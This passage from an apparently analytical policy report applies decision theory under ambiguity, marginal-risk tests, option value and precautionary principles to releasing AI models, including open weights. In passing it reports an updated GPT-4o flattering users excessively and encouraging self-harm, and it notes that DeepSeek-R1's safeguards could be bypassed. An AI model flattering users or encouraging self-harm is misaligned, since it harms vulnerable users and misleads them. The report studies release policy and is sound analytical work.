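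In the worked release, Q contains one distribution for each tail index. Release brings a net gain of almost $20 billion a year under either of the thinner tails and a net loss of $8.3 billion under the fattest. Restricting access gives up the benefits and avoids the added attacks, so its net gain is zero under all three. The maxmin planner compares the worst cases, a loss of $8.3 billion for release and zero for restriction, and restricts. The two thinner tails don't affect this choice, and neither would adding more distributions under which release brings a net gain.

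A less extreme rule also gives some weight to the best case. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, uses the formula

V(f) = h × (worst expected utility) + (1 − h) × (best expected utility)

where h, between 0 and 1, measures caution. Maxmin is the case h = 1. The general formula lets h differ between options, but if it is the same for all of them, the planner restricts the release when h is above about 71%.

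Neither release nor restriction is better under all three tails. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that in such cases a planner can defend a choice as reasonable under a stated criterion but cannot call it optimal. It names expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret as possible criteria. Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one under a given distribution. The largest regret is $8.3 billion for release and almost $20 billion for restriction, so minimax regret favours release. Expected welfare also favours release, while maximin favours restriction.

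### The smooth model

Maxmin ignores every distribution except the worst. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep all of them. The planner gives each distribution i a weight π_i, works out the expected utility of an option under each one, and then computes

V(f) = Σ π_i × φ(E_i[U(f)])

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out as expected utility rises. Its curvature represents ambiguity aversion, much as the curvature of U represents risk aversion. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility, and as φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches maxmin.

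Suppose the second urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, and φ is the square root. A bet on red has an expected payoff of $100 if the urn is all red and $0 if it is all black. The square roots of these payoffs, 10 and 0, average 5, which is the square root of 25, so the player values the bet at $25. A bet on the first urn has an expected payoff of $50 in either case, so the player values it at $50.

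In the worked example, release gains a total of $39.8 billion under the two thinner tails and loses $8.3 billion under the fattest. A planner who gives the three tails equal weight restricts release if they count a dollar lost under the fattest tail more than 4.8 times as much as a dollar gained under the others. This is equivalent to giving the fattest tail a weight above about 71% instead of 33%.

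Suppose φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where x is in billions of dollars a year and θ measures aversion to ambiguity. The planner restricts the model when θ is above about 0.126. A planner with that θ would reject any policy with an expected loss of $6 billion under one of two equally credible distributions, however large its expected gain under the other. That loss is 0.006% of world consumption, and few governments would give up an unlimited gain to avoid an even chance of it. A smooth planner with a more ordinary attitude to ambiguity therefore releases the model, much as a planner who averages the costs does.

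The two rules differ because the stakes are small. Any smooth curve is almost straight over small changes in welfare, so ambiguity aversion modelled with such a curve hardly affects a decision worth 0.02% of world consumption. Maxmin doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so a maxmin planner would restrict even if all the sums were a million times smaller.

### What ambiguity aversion did to climate policy

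Climate economists have put these rules into full policy models. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, applied the smooth model and found that greater ambiguity aversion could justify either more or less abatement (cutting emissions). In a widely used model of the climate and the economy, though, abatement became more valuable as ambiguity aversion rose, and in some plausible cases the increase was very large. According to the published version, *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy* (2013), the effect on welfare in those cases was comparable to that of parameters economists have studied much more. These results concern the value of given policies, so they do not show how much the best policy would change.

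KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of a study by Liu, Wang and Zhang, reports how far it moved in a newer model. The model's planner follows the smooth rule and is averse to one source of ambiguity at a time, with the study's aversion parameter set at 10.

| What the planner is averse to not knowing | Best cut in emissions, relative to business as usual |
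|---|---|
| Nothing (no ambiguity) | 51.49% |
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 56.93% |
| How much economic damage warming does | 54.11% |
| How much abatement costs | 48.79% |

Ambiguity about the harm makes the planner more cautious, while ambiguity about the cost of the precaution makes the planner less cautious. When the planner is averse to both, the effects can partly cancel. The shifts are also modest, at most 5.4 percentage points. Liu and co-authors found much larger shifts when the planner believes scientists have overstated the warming or its damage. The best emissions cut can then fall sharply, even to zero.

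*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds a larger effect. It looks for a policy that performs well across several existing climate-economy models with different structures. The most robust policy reaches net-zero carbon emissions by 2050, with warming of 2.2°C on average across the scenarios.

In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni separate the planner's attitude to model uncertainty from how much the models disagree, and measure that disagreement with experts' estimates of climate catastrophes. The distinction is useful for AI because ambiguity aversion favours a precaution only if it narrows the disagreement. If a developer could withhold the capabilities behind the largest attacks, so that α could not fall below 1, the worst expected cost would drop from $28.3 billion to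 $159 million. For this, a planner who averages over the three tails would give up as much as $9.4 billion a year in access benefits, and a maxmin planner as much as $19.8 billion.

By contrast, if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, the restriction would leave the disagreement unchanged. An ambiguity-averse planner would then have no more reason to restrict than an ambiguity-neutral one. This problem does not arise in the climate studies because lower emissions reduce warming whichever climate model is right.

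### Choosing the distributions

A maxmin decision depends heavily on which distributions the planner includes in the set. The release passes only if α is above about 0.53, so the maxmin planner restricts if the set contains any distribution with a fatter tail than that, and otherwise releases. Cirillo and Taleb's range for epidemics includes values above and below 0.53, so the historical data don't determine whether the set should include such a tail.

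Allowing every conceivable tail would rule out almost any release. An α of 0.1, for example, fits none of the historical records but would make the expected cost about $2.3 trillion a year. A planner could instead exclude extreme weights. If the fattest of the original three tails can have a weight of at most 60%, the highest expected cost is $17 billion and the release passes the cost-benefit test, but the planner still has to justify the 60% limit.

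The smooth model handles far-fetched distributions better, because the planner can give them very small weights. For example, a distribution with an α of 0.1 and a weight of 1 in 1,000 adds $2.3 billion to the average cost. The model separates the planner's attitude to ignorance from the ignorance itself, but choosing the weights still requires the knowledge that the planner lacked at the start.

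The planner also has to decide which parts of the calculation are ambiguous. So far, only the tail index has varied. If the added chance of an attack might be 0.3 percentage points a year instead of 0.1, the expected cost triples from $6.8 billion a year to just over $20 billion, so the maxmin planner restricts even when the fattest tail has an α of 0.62.

The benefits of access are ambiguous too, because the share that one new model would add is a guess. A maxmin planner who thinks the benefits could be as low as $5 billion would also restrict at an α of 0.62. Ambiguity about the benefits counts against release here because they arise only if the developer releases the model.

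Unknown probabilities can count in favour of release if restriction also has unknown consequences. Suppose the model would help defenders prevent attacks that other tools make possible. This benefit would be largest when the tail is fattest, which is when the planner most needs it. If defenders prevented three attacks for every ten that the release added, the worst net cost would fall below $20 billion and the maxmin planner would release the model. Liu and co-authors similarly found that doubts about abatement itself made the planner less cautious.

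### Whose distributions?

A planner who consults experts has to combine their beliefs. If three experts each defend one of the three tail indices, the average cost of $9.5 billion matches none of their estimates.

Mudekereza's *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* uses AI regulation as an example of this problem. Some experts expect great benefits from AI and others fear human extinction, and a planner suspects that any of them could be using a wrong model. In the main theorem, the planner adds up people's utilities and wants a decision that is robust to such errors. Under certain conditions on how the planner respects people's preferences, the planner adopts one person's belief for the whole society and never averages people's beliefs. The February 2026 revision keeps this result.

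Averaging the experts' beliefs fails because a cautious planner would weight the experts differently for different policies, trusting the pessimist more when a policy looks dangerous. The combined belief would then change with the policy, which makes it fragile. In the worked example, the planner would have to adopt one expert's tail index. Two of the experts' indices would lead the developer to release the model, and one would not.

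Averaging becomes possible again if people have different tastes and some of them share at least one belief. The second condition may not hold for misuse, since some of the 90% ranges from Righetti's reviewers did not overlap. Where averaging is possible, Mudekereza's planner gives more weight to people who are more confident in their own models. This is risky when the more confident people are not the more accurate ones. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, weighting by confidence would have favoured the language models' estimates, which were narrower and lower than those of the human experts.

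### Changing one's mind

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that these rules lead people to act inconsistently over time. Another of Ellsberg's urns illustrates the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know red has a one-in-three chance. Many of the same people prefer a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow, because they know the first has a two-in-three chance. Both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so the choice is again between red and black. These people therefore violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event that affects two options equally should not influence the choice between them.

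Suppose a maxmin player has bet on black or yellow. The organiser then reveals that the ball is not yellow and offers to exchange the bet for one on red or yellow. The chance of red is now at least one in three, but the chance of black could be zero, so the player accepts. The player has abandoned the original choice because of news that the player knew from the start might come. By the player's original preferences, it would have been better to refuse to hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider such avoidance of free information absurd, and they raise the same objection to ambiguity-averse people who let irrelevant past costs affect their choices.

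A developer that applied maxmin could have the same difficulty. It might approve a pilot followed by a wider release, then want to abandon the plan after a pilot result it had anticipated. Planners can avoid this by keeping to the original plan, or by considering enough extra distributions that their later choices match the plan. In the 90-ball urn, the second solution would require the player to doubt that the chance of red is one in three, despite knowing how many balls are red. This objection is strong against maxmin as a complete theory of rational choice, but weaker against using it once to check a decision made by other means.

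### Events that nobody has listed

In all these examples the planner can list the possible events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is not true of the most capable AI systems. They distinguish the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can name the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities, from the more radical uncertainty that John Kay and Mervyn King later described, in which people cannot even name all the relevant events.

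Drug regulators usually know which harms are possible, even when they don't know how likely they are. They may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how harmful it is. For AI, a set Q of probability distributions that covers only the events people have thought of may leave out the worst distribution, so even a maxmin planner, who plans for the worst distribution in Q, could be too optimistic. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

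They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their remedy, "dark speculation", moves events from the third group to the second in repeated rounds:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, where and in what order.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the story's yearly probability and its losses.
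3. The first team combines these estimates with those for observed events and publishes the result.
4. The team writes a new story, and the process starts again.

The United States already does something similar for terrorism. A federal insurance programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

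If λ is the yearly frequency of an event and ξ its average loss, the estimate after some rounds is

λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

where O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. An analyst who does not speculate notices only a share π of the imagined risk, and so underestimates the total by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I. Suppose that the added attacks in the worked example are purely imagined and have an α of 0.5. An analyst who notices a quarter of this risk estimates a misuse cost of $7.1 billion a year instead of $28.3 billion, and approves a release that should fail.

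The process can also correct exaggerated fears. Because the underwriters work separately from the storytellers, they can give a vivid but far-fetched story a very low probability. In the formal model, this helps if the probabilities they assign fall quickly enough as the imagined disaster gets larger. If they share the storytellers' alarm, one story can push the total over the level at which a regulator would ban a system. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to offset it.

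Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as the benefits of another round exceed its costs. Those benefits are better estimates, ideas for preventing the catastrophe and the value of keeping options open. They concede that imagined events cannot be used to check the underwriters against reality, that writers may favour dramatic or familiar dangers, and that attackers could learn from the stories. An analyst who has speculated at length may also become overconfident and underestimate dangers nobody has yet imagined.

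The method helps more with events missing from the historical record than with fat tails. The formal model assumes a finite average loss, and its proofs use a function that does not exist for an uncapped power law. Capping deaths solves this technical problem. The model also assumes a risk-neutral planner and leaves out the benefits of AI. Storytellers can concentrate on the largest attacks, which a historical record would probably miss, but the underwriters then have to estimate the probability of events unlike any they have priced before.

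The underwriters' answers could determine the result of the worked example. If they thought the release added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 200 million people, the expected cost of that scenario alone would equal the entire $20 billion of access benefits. If they thought it added 1 in a million, the expected cost would be $2 billion. They would have no insurance records showing which estimate was closer to the truth.

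## What changes when releases follow one another and cannot be undone?

To estimate how much danger a release adds, an analyst must compare the world with it to the world without it, and the latter keeps changing because other developers publish models too. If the release includes open weights, the developer also cannot withdraw them after learning how dangerous the model is. The worked example so far leaves out both problems, since it compares one release with an unchanging world and includes only one decision by the developer.

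### The marginal risk test

In October 2023, a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with open weights. Researchers disagreed sharply about these models, with some stressing competition and independent research and others fearing use by scammers and makers of biological weapons. Many studies of the danger showed that a model could give harmful information but did not test whether a person could have found the same information with a search engine.

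In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of their analysis:

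1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a study may show that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails. To complete the analysis, the researcher would also have to show that these emails get past spam filters and that closed models would refuse to write them.

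Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They considered it low in some cases, such as automated searches for software flaws, but mainly concluded that there was too little evidence to judge. They also expected the marginal risk to change as models improved, so a low estimate from early 2024 is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

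In the Commerce Department's July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration also judged open models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, so it advised the government to keep collecting evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that this agency and its British counterparts recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

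### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the test to its own open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In July 2025 it delayed their release for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* OpenAI's researchers trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, as an attacker might, and compared the result with existing models.

According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI accepted that a release could add some biological capability but concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. It published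 the weights in August 2025, its first open weights for a language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

The decision did not rest on the comparison alone. Bengio and colleagues report that the maliciously trained versions also stayed below the "high" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which does not depend on how rival models perform. The comparison is uncomfortable evidence of safety because several of the models in it were already close to the experts' level. If one of those models was too dangerous to publish, a similar score for gpt-oss did not show that it was safe.

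Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a moving target and object that OpenAI made it without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks and did not present comparable tests. Any developer that compares its next model with "existing models" now has gpt-oss and these models in its baseline.

### Clauses about rivals

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will test its models and which safeguards it will apply at each level of danger. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of these frameworks take rivals' models into account, some only implicitly.

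| Developer | Position on other developers' models in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable protection and the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. |
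| Google DeepMind | May adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | Sets its thresholds by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat. |
| Microsoft | Considers what its model adds to other tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Considers what its model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models. |

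The clauses became broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained no such clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowers Google DeepMind's score because the third version of its framework formally lets the company cite marginal risk relative to competitors in deployment decisions.

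Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards on their own models would prevent little harm if a rival's unprotected model is already available. Williams and colleagues object that a developer can rarely verify this. In 2025 Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold, and a developer knows far less about a rival's model. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so one may too easily conclude that a rival's are weaker.

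Even an accurate comparison may not be enough, because attackers can combine two models with different strengths, and accidental harms grow with the number of users whatever rivals do. Williams and colleagues contrast the clauses with a European transport rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That standard rises as transport becomes safer, while the baseline in the AI clauses is set by whichever capable rival has the weakest safeguards.

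*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies the further danger that, if developers also count the models they expect their rivals to release, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. These expectations would then be self-fulfilling.

### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large total even if each increase looks acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects risk to grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline.

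The exponential comes from applying a proportional limit to each release in turn. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people starts at 0.1%. Developers accept any new model that raises the current chance by at most a tenth of its value, and every model raises it by the full tenth. Death tolls have the tail index of epidemics, 0.62, and are capped at world population, so each added 0.1 percentage points costs $6.8 billion a year.

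| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Yearly cost added by the latest release | Yearly cost added by all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10 | 0.26% | $1.6 billion | $11 billion |
| 20 | 0.67% | $4.2 billion | $39 billion |
| 36 | 3.1% | $19 billion | $205 billion |

Every step in the table satisfies the developers' rule, although the yearly chance of an attack is thirty times higher by the end. The standard release rule is stricter. If each release brings $20 billion a year, that rule blocks the 37th model, which would add $21 billion in misuse costs.

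The standard rule would not have made a mistake before then if each model really made its users $20 billion a year better off than the previous one did, because 36 such gains add up to $720 billion a year, well above the $205 billion. The mistake comes from measuring benefits and costs against different baselines. A new model mostly replaces an older one, so a survey that asks users how much they would need to be paid to give up AI altogether overstates what the new model adds. If the 36 releases together were worth only the $172 billion that US adults gain from all chatbots, the series would do more harm than good, even though each release appeared to pass.

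The added risk from each release can also be too small to detect. The 2026 trial with 153 novices could have missed a gain of several percentage points in laboratory success. If ten models each raised graduates' success by half a point, each would look harmless in a trial of that size. Together they would raise it by five points, which would add about $39 billion a year to the misuse cost in Righetti's model of lone attackers.

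Developers could detect this by comparing every new model with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they use this "pre-AI" baseline or a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI baseline shows the total increase, but it is misleading for a single decision. In the table, it would attribute the entire $205 billion to the 36th developer, when withholding that developer's model would save $19 billion.

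Each baseline suits a different decision. A developer releasing one model needs to know how much risk that release adds, whereas a government setting rules for all developers needs to know the total. The difference matters more with open weights, because they raise the post-AI baseline permanently. If a closed model has weak safeguards, the company can fix them and the baseline falls again.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept excuses unacceptable risks. It roughly estimates that the marginal risk from one of the three to ten leading developers is still between a tenth and a third of the total. A commenter disagrees and imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one stopped, it would still be 96%, so each developer could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The post also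 compares developers with laboratories that have poor security and might each start a pandemic. This comparison shows that the commenter's objection is weaker when the risks are smaller. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance a month of starting a pandemic, closing either lowers the combined chance from 1.99% to 1%, so each has almost no excuse for its own risk. Marginal analysis gives developers an easy excuse only when disaster is already very likely or when their models can substitute for each other.

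### If an equivalent model is already available

The defence of open release rests on substitution. Tse and colleagues reason that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. In the worked example, an equivalent open model from a rival would reduce ΔE(C) to zero, so even a small access benefit would justify the release.

This reply is correct, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits. A model that gives attackers nothing new because an equivalent exists usually gives ordinary users little that is new either. A developer who sets the misuse cost at zero because the model is a duplicate therefore cannot count the whole $20 billion as an access benefit. The remaining benefits come from lower prices, a choice of suppliers, or better tools for defenders, and they may be modest.

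It is also hard to judge on the day of release whether two models are equivalent. Tse and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical because people could still bypass its safeguards. They add that later fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards further. They propose setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new comparison with the baseline. Such a comparison cannot reverse an open-weight release, though it can inform the next one.

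The reply also depends on who is deciding. Suppose three developers have equivalent models. Publishing any one of them would add $6.8 billion a year in expected misuse costs, and publishing the others would add nothing more. Once two developers have published, the third prevents none of this cost by withholding its model. If all three had withheld their models, they would have prevented all of it. Each developer can therefore be right about its own release while the industry makes a bad choice.

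### Several catastrophes at once

Even if each safeguard prevents a separate catastrophe, a planner cannot judge them one by one. In 2015, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved this in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their model, several kinds of catastrophe can strike independently, and each permanently lowers consumption. Society would give up a share w of its consumption for ever to prevent one kind of catastrophe if it left all the others alone, but prevention costs a share τ. With relative risk aversion η above 1, they define

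B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

for each catastrophe. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

The costs of the projects multiply instead of adding up as the benefits do, because a society that has already paid for several projects is poorer and the next payment hurts it more.

Suppose η = 2 and society faces six identical threats. Preventing any one of them is worth 30% of consumption and costs 20%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. The score is 1 for preventing none, 1.14 for one, 1.19 for two and 1.17 for three, so the best choice is to prevent two and accept the other four. Preventing all six scores 0.94, which is worse than preventing none.

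Even a small project belongs in the best set only if its B is greater than its K multiplied by (1 + the sum of the other Bs in the set). If society already prevents a catastrophe worth half its consumption, that multiplier is 2, so any small new precaution must be worth more than twice its cost. A restriction that avoided $28.3 billion a year of misuse but gave up $20 billion in access benefits would then fail, although it would pass if considered alone.

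The result favours release in that case, but it fits misuse only loosely, because an attack that kills a million people does not permanently lower everyone's consumption. Martin and Pindyck also assume that each project prevents its own catastrophe regardless of the others. When models are substitutes, one developer's restriction helps only if the others restrict too, and then it helps a great deal. Judging releases separately then errs in the opposite direction, by undervaluing restriction.

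### The value of keeping a choice open

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not remove the existing copies.

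In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how such a difference should enter a cost-benefit analysis. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a planner can develop a piece of wild land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent. Let b₁ be its net benefit in the first period and b₂ its net benefit in the second, which is uncertain now but will be known by then. A planner who preserves the land can develop it later if b₂ turns out to be positive. Developing now is therefore better only if

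b₁ + E[b₂] > E[max(b₂, 0)]

A planner who develops whenever b₁ + E[b₂] is positive would destroy too much wild land. When E[b₂] is positive, the option value is E[max(b₂, 0)] − E[b₂]. Even a planner with no dislike of risk should count it. It is zero if the planner will learn nothing, or if no possible news would change the decision.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, on this idea. When a loss would be irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is or when it might happen, regulators should be willing to pay the option value to stay flexible. Sunstein adds that precautions can also be irreversible, because society cannot recover money sunk into them and patients may die while a useful drug awaits approval. The principle therefore does not always favour delay.

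### Waiting for a year

Suppose again that, in the worked example, the tail indices 1.5, 1 and 0.5 are equally likely, so that the release brings an average net gain of $10.51 billion a year. A developer who could find out the true index by waiting for a year would release the model only at 1.5 or 1, because the release loses money at 0.5. Counting that case as zero, the average gain would be $13.27 billion a year. If the model stays in use until T years from now, the totals in billions of dollars are

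release now: 10.51 × T

wait a year: 13.27 × (T − 1)

Waiting is better only if T is greater than about 4.8 years, because the developer loses the first year's gain of $10.51 billion and then gains only $2.76 billion a year from the option value.

It is optimistic to assume that the developer would learn the tail index within one year. The release adds only a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year, and waiting avoids even that, so the evidence would have to come from research. Laboratory trials might show whether the model can help design more dangerous pathogens, and specialists might rule out the worst scenarios. The table shows what happens if this research succeeds only some of the time and the developer otherwise learns nothing.

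| What the developer expects from the year | Waiting is better if the model stays in use for more than |
|---|---|
| Certain to learn the tail index | 4.8 years |
| Certain to learn it, with a 5% yearly discount rate | 5.3 years |
| One chance in four of learning it | 16 years |
| One chance in ten of learning it | 39 years |

Few models stay in use that long. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so users of even the best model may soon have a better alternative. If the model is obsolete after two years, releasing it now yields $21 billion in total, while waiting yields $13.3 billion. This result depends on the cap on deaths. Without the cap, the expected loss at an index of 0.5 is infinite, and waiting is better whenever the model would be in use for more than a year.

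This calculation assumes that benefits and harms end together, but with open weights they might not. Ordinary users move on to better models, while an attacker may prefer an old model without safeguards to a newer one that refuses. If the access benefits last two years, they total $40 billion. The expected misuse cost, averaged across the three tails, is $9.5 billion a year, so the expected harms exceed the benefits if attackers keep using the model for more than about 4.2 years. A developer can end both the benefits and the harms of an obsolete closed model by shutting it down, but it cannot withdraw published weights.

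### Learning with and without release

Economists have built the same trade-off into models of economy-wide AI adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises growth but may be dangerous. The damage from a disaster is proportional to how productive the technology has become, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous.

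They find that adoption should begin slowly and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because faster growth also puts more at stake in a disaster. Firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since industries would suffer different amounts of damage.

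Their argument supports caution when time brings information, but time brings very little information about rare catastrophes. If a dangerous technology had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it would take about 69 years without one to halve the odds that the technology was dangerous. A developer that relied on this kind of learning would in effect be deciding never to release.

Joshua Gans, also in 2024, objected that the result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge of the danger improves whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the harms only by using it, waiting postpones the discovery, and society should usually adopt faster to find and respond to problems. The case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible.

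Gans is probably right about frequent harms, which developers can learn about from use. People discovered GPT-4o's flattery by using the model, and a few weeks of fraud reports can show developers how criminals use one. But use would reveal almost nothing about the tail index, because the attacks a release adds would be too rare, and each death toll would be only one observation from the distribution the developer wants to know. Open weights also fit Gans's argument worst, since developers cannot monitor how people use them or reverse the release.

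### Limited release and leaks

A developer can get some of both advantages by releasing the model under restricted access first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026. In the worked example, suppose the restricted model produces the same benefits and misuse costs as an open one, and the developer learns the tail index during the first year. The developer earns $10.51 billion in that year and an average of $13.27 billion in each later year. The later figure is higher because the developer withdraws the model if the tail is the fattest one. Restricted release therefore beats both waiting and open release for any model that stays in use for more than a year.

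On the same figures, publishing a model's weights gives up the chance to withdraw it, which is worth $2.76 billion in every year after the first. If the model stays in use for five years, the freedom to download and modify it would have to add at least $2.2 billion a year to the access benefits to make up for that loss. A model that hospitals and researchers want to run on their own machines may easily add that much, but the calculation assumes that removing the safeguards does not add to the misuse cost.

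Restricted access is only partly reversible, however. In 2023 Meta limited its first LLaMA model to certain users, but Kapoor and colleagues note that such limits are hard to enforce and that the weights may in effect become public. Thieves could also steal the weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A 10% chance that the weights leak or are stolen during the first year reduces the option value by 10%, which is a small loss.

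Information leaks more easily than weights do. Closing an attacker's account does not erase the instructions the model has already given, and other developers can train their own models on its answers. A limited release also shows rivals that a capability is achievable. These leaks matter most for the capabilities behind the largest attacks, where one person with the right knowledge may be enough. A developer that wants to keep the option of undoing a release would have to withhold those capabilities from the first users too, and would then learn less about what the capabilities can do.

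A rival can also end the option by publishing an equivalent model with open weights while this developer is still testing. The attacks that the developer hoped to prevent then become possible anyway, and nothing it learns can undo that. If two such rivals each have an independent 50% chance of publishing during the year, there is only a 25% chance that the option remains at the end of it.

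## What do precautionary rules recommend instead?

To calculate the option value of waiting, a developer has to estimate what research might find and how likely each finding is. Precautionary rules need less information, because they allow or require protection against a serious harm before anyone has established its probability. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, and they lead to different release decisions.

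### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. This is the weak form of the principle, and it still requires any precaution to be cost-effective, which Kaivanto takes to mean that it passes a cost-benefit test.

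In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed a strong form of the precautionary principle at a conference in Wisconsin. It covers any threat to health or the environment, does not consider costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. A "super-strong" form forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto notes that this standard is higher than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which requires more than 99% but less than 100% certainty.

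A developer could hardly meet such a burden from experience. To show with 95% confidence that a release adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, it would need to observe about 3,000 years without an attack. Laboratory tests could show much sooner that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But a developer whose model has the capability could not release it under the strong form, no matter how large the benefits.

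Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle's strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, gives examples in which either choice could lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

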